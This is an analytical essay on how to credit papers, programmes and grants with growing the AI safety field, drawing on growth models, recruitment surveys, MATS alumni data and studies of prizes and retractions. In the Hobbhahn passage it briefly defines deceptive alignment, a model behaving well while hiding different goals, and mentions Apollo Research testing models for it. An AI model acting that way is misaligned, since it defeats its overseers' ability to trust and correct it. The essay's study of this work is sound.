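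An estimate can avoid much of this by counting only the first generation of recruits. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, does this for BlueDot Impact, a small organisation that runs AI safety courses. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full time in the field. Assuming the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, the guide credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. Leaving out anyone the alumni recruited may make the figure too low, but it prevents those recruits from being counted twice if the alumni report them too.

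Recruits can also do harm, so a count of compounding effects has to include bad results as well as good ones. Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that many people now doing research or policy work would achieve more by recruiting and training others. A commenter objected that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, results of earlier efforts to interest people in catastrophic risk. If those companies brought dangerous AI closer, counting them might make the whole effort strongly harmful. Others replied that anyone who traces the harms that far must trace the benefits equally far, including the existence of a movement that had worked on the problem for years. That rule is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

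### The haste consideration

The claim that A is responsible for all of B's career assumes that nobody else would ever have recruited B. A well-known argument for recruiting early makes the same assumption. *The haste consideration*, a 2012 blog post by Wage for 80,000 Hours, compares two worlds. In the first, you do nothing useful for two years and then do as much good as you can for the rest of your life. In the second, you spend the two years persuading one person to do good, and then you stop. That person is stipulated to be at least as effective as you and to have otherwise done nothing, so the second world is at least as good as the first. Wage concluded that the next two years of your life could plausibly matter more than all the rest.

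Some readers objected that in the first world you might go on to persuade ten people. Wage answered that the recruit in the second world is at least as good as you at everything, including persuasion, and would do something at least as valuable. This answer extends the argument from one recruit to compound growth. If it takes two years to produce another person like yourself, the number of such people can double every two years, or grow by about 41% a year, and would reach about a million after forty years.

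Toby Ord raised the main difficulty in a comment on the original post. If only four people are interested in a cause, it may be possible to convince them all either early or later. The stipulation that a recruit would otherwise have done nothing is false if they would have joined later anyway.

Tomasik illustrated this in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* with a quantity that grows through 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, then stays at 50 for fifteen more periods. Someone who saw only the first few periods would think the return on an early start was close to 100% a period. But starting one period ahead raises the sum over all 23 periods from 884 to 933, a gain of 5.5%. He also applied the argument to the past. If a movement was growing by 50% a year in 1975, a year of one person's work then would have been worth almost 200,000 such years in 2005, which he found hard to believe. Many movements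 also shrink after they peak, in which case an early start may just bring the peak forward.

Experience in effective altruism supported the sceptics. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, a forum post written nine years after Wage's, put the movement's growth at more than 50% a year around 2010 and about 10% by 2018 to 2020. Its writer had recruited close friends first and found everyone after them harder to persuade, so r falls as a recruiter brings in more people.

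The author also complained that recruits kept their old priorities when the movement's leaders changed theirs. A reply showed that recruiting could still be better than doing the work yourself. Suppose a year of recruiting produces two years of work by others, and you later decide that a different problem is ten times as important. If only a quarter of that work moves to the new problem with you, you have gained six months of work on it, which is worth five years on the old problem. If you had spent the year working on the old problem yourself, you would have gained only one year of work on it. The author accepted the correction, but thought that very few recruits switch in practice. Recruiting also takes time that could be spent working out what the priorities should be.

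The post reported a similar slowdown in AI safety, but more recent figures do not show one. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did in 2025, growth of roughly 50% a year. The levelling off may come later. But 80,000 Hours attributes part of the growth to public interest in large language models, and growth of that kind does not compound in the way Wage described.

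### Causing growth or bringing it forward

How much a ceiling matters can be worked out for a simple field. Suppose it has 100 researchers and someone adds 10 more. Without a ceiling, the field grows continuously at 25% a year, and so does the extra group. With a ceiling of K people, growth slows as the field fills up, following the logistic equation

dN/dt = 0.25 N (1 − N/K)

where N is the number of researchers. For a ceiling of 10,000, the difference that the 10 newcomers make is:

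| Years later | Extra researchers, no ceiling | Extra researchers, ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 122 | 98 |
| 20 | 1,484 | 229 |
| 40 | 220,265 | 4 |

For the first ten years the two columns are so close that they would be hard to distinguish using data on the field's growth, but after forty years one figure is about 50,000 times the other. An evaluator who fits an exponential curve to a young field's growth and extends it for decades is therefore making an assumption they cannot test with the data.

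With the ceiling, adding 10 people has the same effect as moving the whole curve forward in time. The head start is the time the field would have needed to grow from 100 to 110 by itself:

4 × ln[(110 × 9,900) / (100 × 9,890)] ≈ 0.385 years

That is under five months. Without the ten recruits, the field would still have gained the 98 extra researchers of year ten, but a few months later. A foundation that paid for the ten could truthfully report that it brought the field's growth forward by almost five months. This is a clearer claim than a number of extra researchers, which depends on the year in which they are counted.

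A short head start can still be valuable. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, gave a formula for its worth when the eventual size of a movement is fixed:

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × head start

In the example this comes to 9,900 × 0.385, or about 3,800 years of research, which is 380 years for each person added. Cotton-Barratt's own example was a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra members bring the movement's growth forward by a day. A day's work by the 90,000 people yet to join is about 250 years, so each extra member is worth about 25 years. The figure falls to 2.5 years if the movement will stop at 20,000 people, and rises to around 2,500 if it will reach 10 million.

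These figures should be reduced for several reasons. Cotton-Barratt warned that counting new members overstates the head start, perhaps by up to a factor of ten, unless the outreach also replaces the people who were already about to join. In a foreword added in 2017, he noted that large movements have diminishing returns and spend more effort on coordination, so twice as many people may do much less than twice as much good. This matters because nearly all of the 3,800 years come from having a large field slightly sooner. The formula also assumes that members drive the growth. If 25 people a year join because of news about AI, regardless of who is already in the field, then adding 10 researchers makes the field only 10 people larger, and that gain doesn't grow over time.

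A contributor can affect a field's eventual size as well as how fast it grows. Cotton-Barratt considered a controversial act that brings 300 people into a movement of 10,000 but puts off 1% of everyone who might ever join. At the movement's current size, that 1% is only 100 people, so the act initially gains more people than it loses. But if the movement would otherwise have grown to a million, it will end up 10,000 smaller, and within twenty years of reaching its full size it will have lost more than twice as much work as it gained. The same reasoning applies to an alignment paper that wins attention by overstating its results, because most of the people it puts off would not have joined until years later.

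### How much time is left

The value of a head start also depends on when AGI arrives. Tomasik acknowledged that haste matters more if AGI arrives while the field is still growing quickly, because work done afterwards may matter little. In that case, a head start makes the field larger when AGI arrives, which matters even if the field would eventually have caught up without it.

But a deadline also cuts off most of the compounding. In the field with 100 researchers and a ceiling of 10,000, the value of each added researcher depends heavily on how many years count:

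| Years that count | Extra years of research per person added |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 40 |
| No limit | 380 |

Over three years, most of the benefit comes from the newcomer's own work. Over ten years, three quarters of it comes from other people who joined because of the newcomer. A deadline therefore makes delay harmful, but it also makes recruitment less valuable relative to doing the research oneself.

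In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord weighed these effects when the deadline looked distant. He thought an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much if done early, because researchers understand a distant problem poorly and may work on the wrong part of it. He made an exception for early research that gives a subject enough academic credibility to attract many more researchers. He advised emphasising growth and changes of direction over the next decade, with more direct research in the decades after that.

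Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Among the most prominent researchers, the median date was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years for growth to produce results. The decade he had in mind ended in 2024, so by his timetable effort should already be shifting from growth to direct work, and anyone who now expects AGI within a few years should want a faster shift.

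### The scarcest input

All these calculations assume that an extra researcher can start work and bring in others. This assumption fails if newcomers need something the field lacks, such as places in a training programme that is already turning applicants away. Suppose a field has 10 supervisors who can each train 4 people, giving it 40 places. If 60 qualified people apply, one more applicant usually adds no trainees, while one more supervisor adds 4. If 30 apply, there are places to spare, so one more applicant adds a trainee and one more supervisor adds none. A paper that attracts applicants can therefore have a large field-building effect in one year and almost none in another, depending on whether supervisors have room for more trainees.

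The scarce input also sets the speed of the feedback loop. If training takes two years and one trainee in four becomes a supervisor, the number of supervisors doubles every two years. A hundred more applicants would not change that rate, but better applicants might if more of them became supervisors.

Supervision seems to be scarce. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that technical organisations lacked senior people who could supervise others, even when they had money to hire. These organisations therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, which kept promising juniors out and did not develop new supervisors. MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

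Other organisations report other shortages. 80,000 Hours thinks the field is short of people to run its programmes. The policy institute IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. MATS and 80,000 Hours both work on recruiting and training people, so they might be expected to see shortages there, but neither describes a simple lack of interested beginners, the shortage that an exciting paper would most directly relieve.

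In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought a lack of credible research was the main limit on attention to existential risk, whereas charities fighting global poverty already had plenty of good work to show. He concluded that research demonstrating a believable way to help was one of the best ways to grow the field, and probably mattered more than research with the largest immediate effect. An early alignment result could therefore deserve a good deal of field-building credit that a similar result would not earn in 2026, when outsiders no longer need to be shown that the work is possible.

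What limits the field's growth may soon change again. Commenters on Bergal's post expected donations from people who hold shares in Anthropic, and the company has since gone public. If money becomes plentiful, another grant will be worth less, and people who can spend money well will be worth more. An estimate of what to fund next should use the shortage expected when the recruits finish training, which may differ from the one the foundation sees today.

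### Recruits who arrive late

AI systems may take over the work that a recruit is training to do. A commenter on Bergal's post argued in 2026 that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than the leading AI systems. The commenter expected very powerful AI in 2028 and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

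AI systems are improving faster than students can train. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that leading public models succeeded about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The length of such tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, models will handle tasks about ten times as long by the end of a student's first year.

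One person replied to the commenter that little of the field's impact comes from research anyway, and that newcomers can explain the risks to the public, advise officials or build tools that help governments cooperate. The commenter agreed that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications, but pointed out that people who cannot contribute to research find it harder to attract mentors and collaborators. The first reply is a reason to value some recruits, but not those whom a technical paper has drawn into similar technical work.

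Another reply was that newcomers no longer need five years of experience, because they can use AI models to fill the gaps in their knowledge. The MATS interviews give some reason to doubt this. Managers said that senior engineers gained far more from AI tools because they noticed when generated code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted bad code that somebody later had to rewrite. The organisations expected demand for junior technical roles to fall within two to five years, but at the time of the interviews many still wanted people who could run experiments quickly.

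David Africa made a more detailed forecast in March in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). He expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work, such as running a defined experiment, within 6 to 12 months. He did not expect a similar change within 18 months in the work of turning vague worries into precise questions or judging which directions matter. He advised the field to stop funding people mainly to carry out experiments and to invest in senior researchers with good judgment. Those researchers also supervise others, so on his view the existing shortage of supervisors will get worse as AI improves. He acknowledged that a breakthrough in checking AI-generated arguments could suddenly automate the harder work too.

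One participant in the discussion replied that they had often seen people, even some university students, start useful work less than a year after first becoming involved. If so, someone who joins now may still have time to help before 2028. They have much less time to gain experience, train others and see those people do the same, which is where the large multipliers come from. An estimate for a new recruit should therefore rest mainly on the work they will do themselves in the next few years.

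Some of that work could remain useful even after AI systems become better researchers than the person who did it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research agenda can be useful, because people can later direct capable AI systems to pursue it. Without such agendas, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. This argument gives a late recruit more reason to develop a neglected line of research than to join the people running experiments on a popular one.

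## What researchers say drew them into the field

The formulas so far assume we know that a particular paper, programme or grant helped bring a researcher into the field. This is usually unknown, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the researcher. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran surveys for this purpose in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its own grants.

### Who answered in 2020

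Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the first survey between September and November 2020. They invited 242 people and 217 (about 90%) replied, even though the questionnaire probably took a typical respondent three hours. Each respondent could take $200 or have it sent to a charity. Nearly all of them did, or were interested in doing, work that Open Philanthropy considered especially important for the long-term future. Many focused on risks from advanced AI, and others on biosecurity or on expanding the effective altruism movement.

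Open Philanthropy chose whom to survey by asking well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers they expected to be unusually valuable, preferably people who had become prominent since mid-2017. Nobody could volunteer. As a guide, advisers were to recommend someone only if they would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent that person from being shut out of the field forever. Some of the advisers worked for organisations that appeared in the questionnaire.

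Few of the people invited declined, so their absence can't have changed the results much. But the high response rate doesn't correct for the absence of people who were never invited. Rose describes the data as primarily about success stories, with very little on people who started towards this work and then left, or who might have started under different conditions. The survey missed anyone whom a book or an organisation had put off completely, so it could detect positive field-building effects much better than negative ones.

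### How the questionnaire measured influence

Respondents first described how they had come to their current work. They then listed anything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact on the world, compared with people of similar ability and background, and chose the four most important items. Later they rated how much each of 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms had helped or hindered them, and named the three that had helped most.

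These questions were about impact in general, so the answers mix recruitment with training and employment. A course could score well for making someone better at a job they would have taken anyway. The weighted results gave more influence to respondents with more promising careers. OpenAI scored well in those results because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact.

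The four factors were unranked, and rating one organisation highly did not reduce another's score, although each person could choose "helped me a lot" at most three times. Open Philanthropy's analysts calculated the percentages in the results in two ways. They converted the ratings into points (10 for "helped me a lot", 3 for "helped me", 1 for "slightly helped me", and the equivalent negative values for harm) and calculated each item's share of the total. They also calculated each item's share of the 867 factors that people had listed. If someone mentioned career coaching from 80,000 Hours, half a listing went to the organisation and half to the coach.

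The analysts divided by the total, so the shares add up to 100%, but this doesn't solve the problem of double counting. If the student who needed a grant and either a paper or a talk listed only those three influences, each would get a third of her credit, although the grant's Shapley value is two thirds. A list of influences doesn't show which of them could have replaced one another. The questionnaire did ask whether another event would have had a similar effect, but none of the four published measures of impact uses the answers.

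### Different questions, different rankings

The results also depended on which influences the analysts compared:

| Type of influence | Share among the 34 items in the table | Share when direct contact with specific people counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Specific people | not included | about 30% |
| Books, articles and other content | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | about 10% |

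The last column covers only the 38% of factors that the analysts could assign to a particular person, organisation, work or platform. The rest included a supportive family, an open-minded temperament and "the EA community". Books and articles therefore made up about 6% of all the factors respondents named. An evaluator could honestly report that written work received 25%, 15% or 6% of the credit.

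Showing people a list of names changed their answers. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents saw its name, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unprompted. It knew who had given each answer, and its analysts advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking. Local effective altruism groups ranked first or joint first without a list, but fourth or seventh with one. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth chose a top influence from the list over one they had earlier put among their four most important factors.

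The analysts suspected that when asked whether an organisation had helped them, some people instead answered whether they liked it. But a list can also remind people of something that did matter, and they get no such reminder of a paper that isn't on it. Open Philanthropy had no reason to trust one measure over the others, so it recommended giving all four about equal weight.

The survey's staff had thought it plausible that a few recruitment efforts were more than 100 times as effective as others, but they changed their minds when the best items in the table received only about 40 times as many points as the worst. The scoring partly explains the smaller gap. An influence that changed someone's whole career could earn at most 10 points, while one that helped slightly earned 1, so the method could not record more than a tenfold difference for any one person. A paper that brought in three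 people who would otherwise have done nothing useful could score lower than a newsletter that 31 people found slightly helpful.

### The 2023 results

Coefficient Giving has published less about the second survey. Bergal gives the main results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, as evidence that deliberate efforts to recruit and train people can change careers. The respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and training organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Each named the four most important influences on their career without seeing a list. The table covers 329 people, and these are some of its rows:

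| Influence | Respondents who named it | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Overall, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

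These are percentages of people, each of whom could name four influences, so the column could add up to 400%. The 25% for university groups therefore does not mean that the groups deserve a quarter of the credit. If everybody named four influences, the groups received about 6% of all mentions. The 60% counts someone who named a partner, a parent, a book and one funded conference the same as someone who named four funded programmes. It also doesn't show how many of these programmes would have found another funder.

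Bergal warns that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit and train people. Those organisations are more likely to know the people they have helped, which inflates their percentages. Respondents also knew that a funder of many such programmes was asking, which may have brought those programmes to mind. Coefficient Giving tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the published percentages are unadjusted.

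The data are also old. Bergal says they mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when many more people reached AI safety through effective altruism. People now more commonly encounter AI safety directly, so effective altruism groups and conferences may no longer rank as high. The first survey had a similar lag and mostly recorded influences from 2015 to 2018. Open Philanthropy estimated that respondents often took two to four years from first hearing about these ideas to becoming involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. A similar survey in 2026 would therefore miss most of the people who joined because of a paper published in 2025.

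### Why no technical paper appears

None of the table's 27 rows is a technical paper. The rows for individual authors and one personal blog total 106 mentions, although some people may have named more than one of them. Most of these authors are known for books and essays that a reader can follow without training in machine learning.

This is some evidence that one or two famous alignment results had not directly drawn in a large share of these people by 2022. A paper named by 17 of the 329 would have tied with MacAskill's writing. The table can't rule out a large effect from papers in general, because its smallest rows have five people each. If 50 respondents had each named a different paper, papers would have influenced more people than Yudkowsky's writing did, but none would have had its own row. The table also groups writing by author, so a technical paper by Bostrom or Yudkowsky would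 be counted in the author's total, not listed separately. Many respondents worked in policy or ran programmes, so the percentage who named a paper would probably be higher among technical researchers alone.

Papers can also influence recruits indirectly, through other people. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave Bergal a long list of influences, including a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, a summer camp, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships. He then took a job at Anthropic, where Chris Olah mentored him and he found that mechanistic interpretability suited him. Nanda's list doesn't include a paper, but Olah had been publishing research on the subject for years, and without that research the job might not have existed. A survey of recruits would miss the contribution of such papers even if it recorded the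 mentorship.

A result might persuade a foundation to fund a subject, or a training programme to offer places in it. Recruits would then say the programme drew them into the field, perhaps without having heard of the result. Anyone could make this plausible claim about any paper, so it can't justify a particular amount of credit. Better evidence would come from asking mentors, programme managers and grantmakers which results changed what they offered, and what they would have offered otherwise.

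In 2022 Vael Gates helped run a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. Twenty-eight machine learning researchers who had published at leading conferences rated eight introductory posts, essays and talks by how much they liked, agreed with and learned from them. They preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. They rated a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest and a talk on existential risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lowest. Several pieces popular in effective altruism also received low ratings.

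The study gives a reason to think that technical work can appeal to researchers who are unmoved by philosophical arguments. However, everyone read the pieces in the same order with the authors' names attached, and a talk by Gates came second. None of the eight pieces reported a new alignment result, and the study measured approval but did not track careers. One commenter pointed out that the most popular pieces were among the less direct about extreme risks. If so, such pieces might attract more people but lead them to topics that matter less.

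Later surveys have not filled this gap. The MATS alumni surveys of 2024 and 2025 focused on what the programme had done for its participants, and their published results do not cover which papers or topics led people to apply.

### Several necessary influences on one person

Many influences can matter in a single career. Bergal asked several people whose work she considered valuable how they came to do it, and she acknowledges that she cherry-picked the examples.

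Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Someone gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He went on to study machine learning, received a personal grant in 2022, paused his doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He also said that philanthropists' starting capital allowed him to try, and that his personal grant removed his excuses for not doing safety work. He added that people in the San Francisco Bay Area, including his MATS mentor, encouraged him to start.

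If MATS and the starting capital were both necessary, each could be credited with everything Apollo has achieved, and so could any funder whose grant MATS needed to stay open. Hobbhahn's account doesn't show how much credit each deserves, because he would need to know what he would have done if only one had been missing.

The book is part of Hobbhahn's story, but he did not mention it when Bergal asked what had mattered most. MATS was also where he concluded that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it is hiding different goals, comes from earlier theoretical research. That research helped determine what his company does, yet he did not name any of it. Recent programmes and conversations may be easier to remember than something read years earlier, and people may not think of an idea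 as an influence once they take it for granted.

Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, said that being around people who planned careers in AI safety, in his case the members of a Harvard student group, was "probably necessary" for him to consider one seriously. He said the chance to do an internship at Redwood was "necessary" for him to take a full-time job there. He also thought that a conversation with Buck Shlegeris at the student group's retreat had probably made the difference to getting that job.

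These claims describe different effects on Kaufman's career. He might never have entered the field without the student group, so its effect could include all his work there. Without the conversation or the internship, he might have done similar research elsewhere, in which case the effect would be only the difference between the two jobs. A survey that records all three only as important influences would not show this distinction. Kaufman also became more worried as language models improved, which was not an effect of any recruitment programme.

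Others said a programme had brought their careers forward. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed that the people she met at Oxford had made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell thought he would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship had made him useful much faster. If these guesses are right, neither career should count as a full addition to the field. But the guesses are uncertain, because people can't know what they would have done otherwise.

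### What MATS alumni report

Alumni surveys cover people whose connection with a programme is certain. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 former participants answered a survey from MATS. Its published analysis, from May 2026, counts the ways in which they thought the programme had helped:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened their CV | 30 |
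| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |

The accompanying text concludes that people mainly named connections and stronger CVs and named skills less often, which contradicts the table. The difference matters because the field gains a better researcher when someone learns a skill. A stronger CV may only help its owner get a job that another good candidate would have filled, in which case much of the benefit comes at the other candidate's expense. A CV or a reference can still be valuable if it helps an employer choose the better candidate.

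The figures for alumni's employers are also a weak basis for an estimate. In the latest group, 94% are listed as working for an AI safety organisation and 100% for a leading AI company, but the accompanying text puts the share at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more. Engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer the survey, so MATS (2026) recommends reading the results as an upper bound.

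An earlier MATS survey, in 2024, asked more directly what would have happened otherwise. It had 72 respondents, 46% of the alumni it covered. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and someone who says "possibly" might think the chance was only 10%. Some alumni thought MATS had instead sped up their publications, 14% by one to six months and 10% by more than six months.

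In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. They might still have needed the mentors and offices. A foundation that paid only for stipends should therefore claim less credit than one that paid for mentors, even if both funded the same people.

### The missing comparison group

MATS's best-known figure is that 80% of the people who finished the programme before 2025 now work directly on AI safety or security. This doesn't show how many would be working in the field without MATS, and there are reasons to think many would. The programme is very selective: for summer 2026, it made about 120 offers from about 2,200 applications. MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was a particularly good predictor of success, and many of those who got in already had contacts in the field.

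Other programmes report similar figures. Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, collected the public profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, including MATS. By a quick estimate, about 80% of them still worked in the field. The programmes differ in length, subject and purpose, so a similar figure for all of them may reflect who applies more than what any one programme teaches. Clay also found that 139 of the 647, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. At least two programmes could count each of these people as a success, so adding up their totals would count some careers twice. Clay left counterfactual impact as an open question and asked for collaborators to work on it.

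Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, has argued that many of the applicants it rejects are strong researchers or engineers with no better options. He would prefer an independent team to study the programme's impact. That team could start by checking in a few years what the summer 2026 participants and the roughly 63 people on the waiting list are doing. Using invented figures, if 80% of participants and 60% of the waiting list were then working in the field, the programme would have caused about 20 in every 100 participants to work in it, rather than 80.

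This comparison would be fair only if the two groups started out alike. They might be fairly close, because selection is imprecise. MATS found that application information explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the people they accepted. But if the groups are that similar, each participant displaces somebody almost as good, and some people on the waiting list will have taken places in other fellowships and displaced applicants there.

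The same study would be harder for a paper, because papers have no waiting list. An evaluator would need an event that exposed some potential recruits but not others to a result, for reasons unrelated to their existing interest.

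## What other sciences show about attention, status and entry

Prizes come close to being natural experiments, because a committee suddenly draws attention to one topic and passes over others that had been growing just as fast. Researchers can then compare the prizewinning topic with the others. Retractions and funding cut-offs allow similar comparisons, and a few teams have run true experiments. None of these studies covers alignment. Several are about biomedicine, and others cover many academic fields or people's behaviour on websites.

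### Scientific prizes

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each of these with five topics from the same discipline that had not won a prize, chosen so that the two groups had grown alike in each of the ten years before the prize on six measures, including papers, citations and new entrants.

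The groups began to diverge the year after the prize. This is how far ahead the prizewinning topics were ten years later:

| Yearly measure | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Researchers who kept publishing on the topic | 55% |
| Researchers publishing on the topic for the first time | 37% |
| Star scientists (the 5% most cited in the discipline) | 47% |

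The prizewinning topics' leads over their matches grew slowly, reaching between 17% and 30% after five years. Over the whole decade, these topics averaged about 23% more new entrants than their matches. Many topics did not benefit, however. About 60% outgrew their own matches, compared with the half or so expected by chance.

Jin and colleagues describe the relationship between prizes and a topic's growth as non-causal. Prize committees look for important work, so they may pick topics that are about to grow anyway. Matching on past growth can't rule this out, because a breakthrough made the year before the prize would hardly show in the earlier figures. Growth was strongest when the winner had started on the topic recently, which is consistent both with prizes causing growth and with committees picking topics that were about to grow. Anyone who credits a famous alignment paper with the growth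 that followed it faces the same difficulty.

Money does not seem to explain the growth. The team could trace grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 2,853 of the topics. These topics had no more NIH money than their matches before the prize, and that funding stayed level afterwards while the number of researchers rose. Other funders may have paid for some of the growth, but the NIH figures suggest that attention can bring researchers to a topic without an increase in its funding.

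Some of these people left other work to come. Of the new entrants, 46% were publishing their first paper, and the rest had already published on something else. The study's design could also exaggerate the gain. Suppose a prizewinning topic and its matched topic would each have attracted 100 newcomers, and the prize leads ten people to choose the first over the second. The prizewinning topic then leads by 110 to 90, or 22%, although science as a whole has gained nobody. The team found nothing unusual in how the matched topics grew after the prize, so the real distortion is probably smaller. However, newcomers could have come from all over a large discipline without any single topic visibly shrinking.

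### Attention to neighbouring work

*Status Spillovers*, by Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, tested more directly whether one scientist's success takes attention away from others. The team studied 393 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment is among the highest honours for a US life scientist in mid-career. The team found 23,336 older papers on subjects very close to the appointees' recent work and paired each with a paper on an unrelated subject from the same journal issue.

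Citations to the two sets of papers followed the same trend until the appointments. Afterwards, the neighbouring papers received about 7% fewer citations a year than the comparison papers, and their citation rate never recovered.

The citations that the neighbouring papers lost did not all go to the winners. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) found in *Matthew* that an appointment raised citations to the winner's own earlier papers only slightly and for a short time. Each winning paper also had about 27 neighbours, so it would have needed a very large gain to offset their losses. The neighbours lost citations mainly from papers in the same narrow area, and the papers that still cited them tended to be on more distant subjects. Reschke and colleagues suggest that scientists saw the area as belonging to the winner and moved their own work elsewhere.

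The effect was different in less prestigious areas. The estimates imply that neighbours gained about 12% where papers had mostly appeared in journals of below-median standing, and lost about 17% in the more prestigious half. This is probably because a prize reassures outsiders that an obscure subject is worth their time, which an established subject doesn't need. Papers that shared an author with the winner's work lost nothing.

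These results are compatible with the growth of prizewinning topics. Jin and colleagues studied topics broad enough to have their own Wikipedia articles, while the areas around the neighbouring papers contained only about 126 papers each. A prize might attract people to a broad topic while driving them away from the winner's specific area within it. The two teams also used different measures. A topic could grow while its older papers lost citations if newcomers cited the winner and ignored everyone else's earlier work.

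A famous alignment result could likewise bring people into interpretability as a whole but draw attention away from rival approaches to the same problem. The effect on those rivals may depend on the field's standing. When few outsiders took alignment seriously, one group's success probably helped the others. Such a benefit is less likely in subjects that now have large teams at leading AI companies.

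### Retractions

A result that turns out to be wrong can also reduce citations to related work. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied 1,104 retracted biomedical papers. After each retraction, closely related papers that shared no author with the retracted one received about 6% fewer citations than papers printed next to them in the same journals.

The team also measured new work in the affected areas, using retractions where nobody could rely on the original results. They compared 565 of these areas with 1,076 control areas:

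| Outcome after the retraction | Change relative to control areas |
|---|---|
| New papers | −27% |
| NIH grants | −68% |
| NIH money | −74% |

The funding figures probably overstate how far the NIH withdrew. The team counted a grant only if it led to a paper in the area within three years. If a scientist kept a grant but used it to study something else, it wasn't counted. The data therefore can't show whether funders or researchers left first.

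Some of the decline may have been sensible, because a retraction can reveal that a line of research is a dead end. But the reason for the retraction mattered even when the results were equally useless. Related papers lost about 8% of their citations when the retraction was for fraud, and none when it was for an honest mistake. Academics cited related papers about 5% less often, while researchers at companies cited them about as often as before. Azoulay and colleagues think that academics were partly protecting their reputations by avoiding a tainted subject. They acknowledge that fraud may instead make people suspect there is more of it in the same area.

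Avoiding a tainted subject can delay useful work. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang and colleagues announced that they had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The journal retracted the paper within a year, and the South Korean government reduced its investment in stem cell research for five years. In 2007 a team at Harvard showed that some of the paper's lesser claims pointed to another workable method.

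About one paper in ten thousand is formally retracted. Results that other people can't reproduce are more common. Some of the retracted papers in the study had results that were in doubt for reasons like this, and related papers lost about 9% of their citations. Losses were also greater in fast-growing areas, at 14% compared with 3% elsewhere. Alignment is growing quickly, so an estimate of how much a striking result helps the field grow should allow for the chance that the result fails and discredits similar work.

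### Success handed out at random

Prizes and retractions usually reflect something about the work itself, so researchers have to assign success at random to find out whether it alone leads to more success. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) describes experiments in which the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues did this on several websites. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they took 200 new projects with no backers and gave money to a random 100. Of these, 70% attracted other donors, compared with 39% of the rest. On Epinions, a site that paid people for popular product reviews, 90% of the reviews they endorsed later earned a top rating, compared with 77% of the others.

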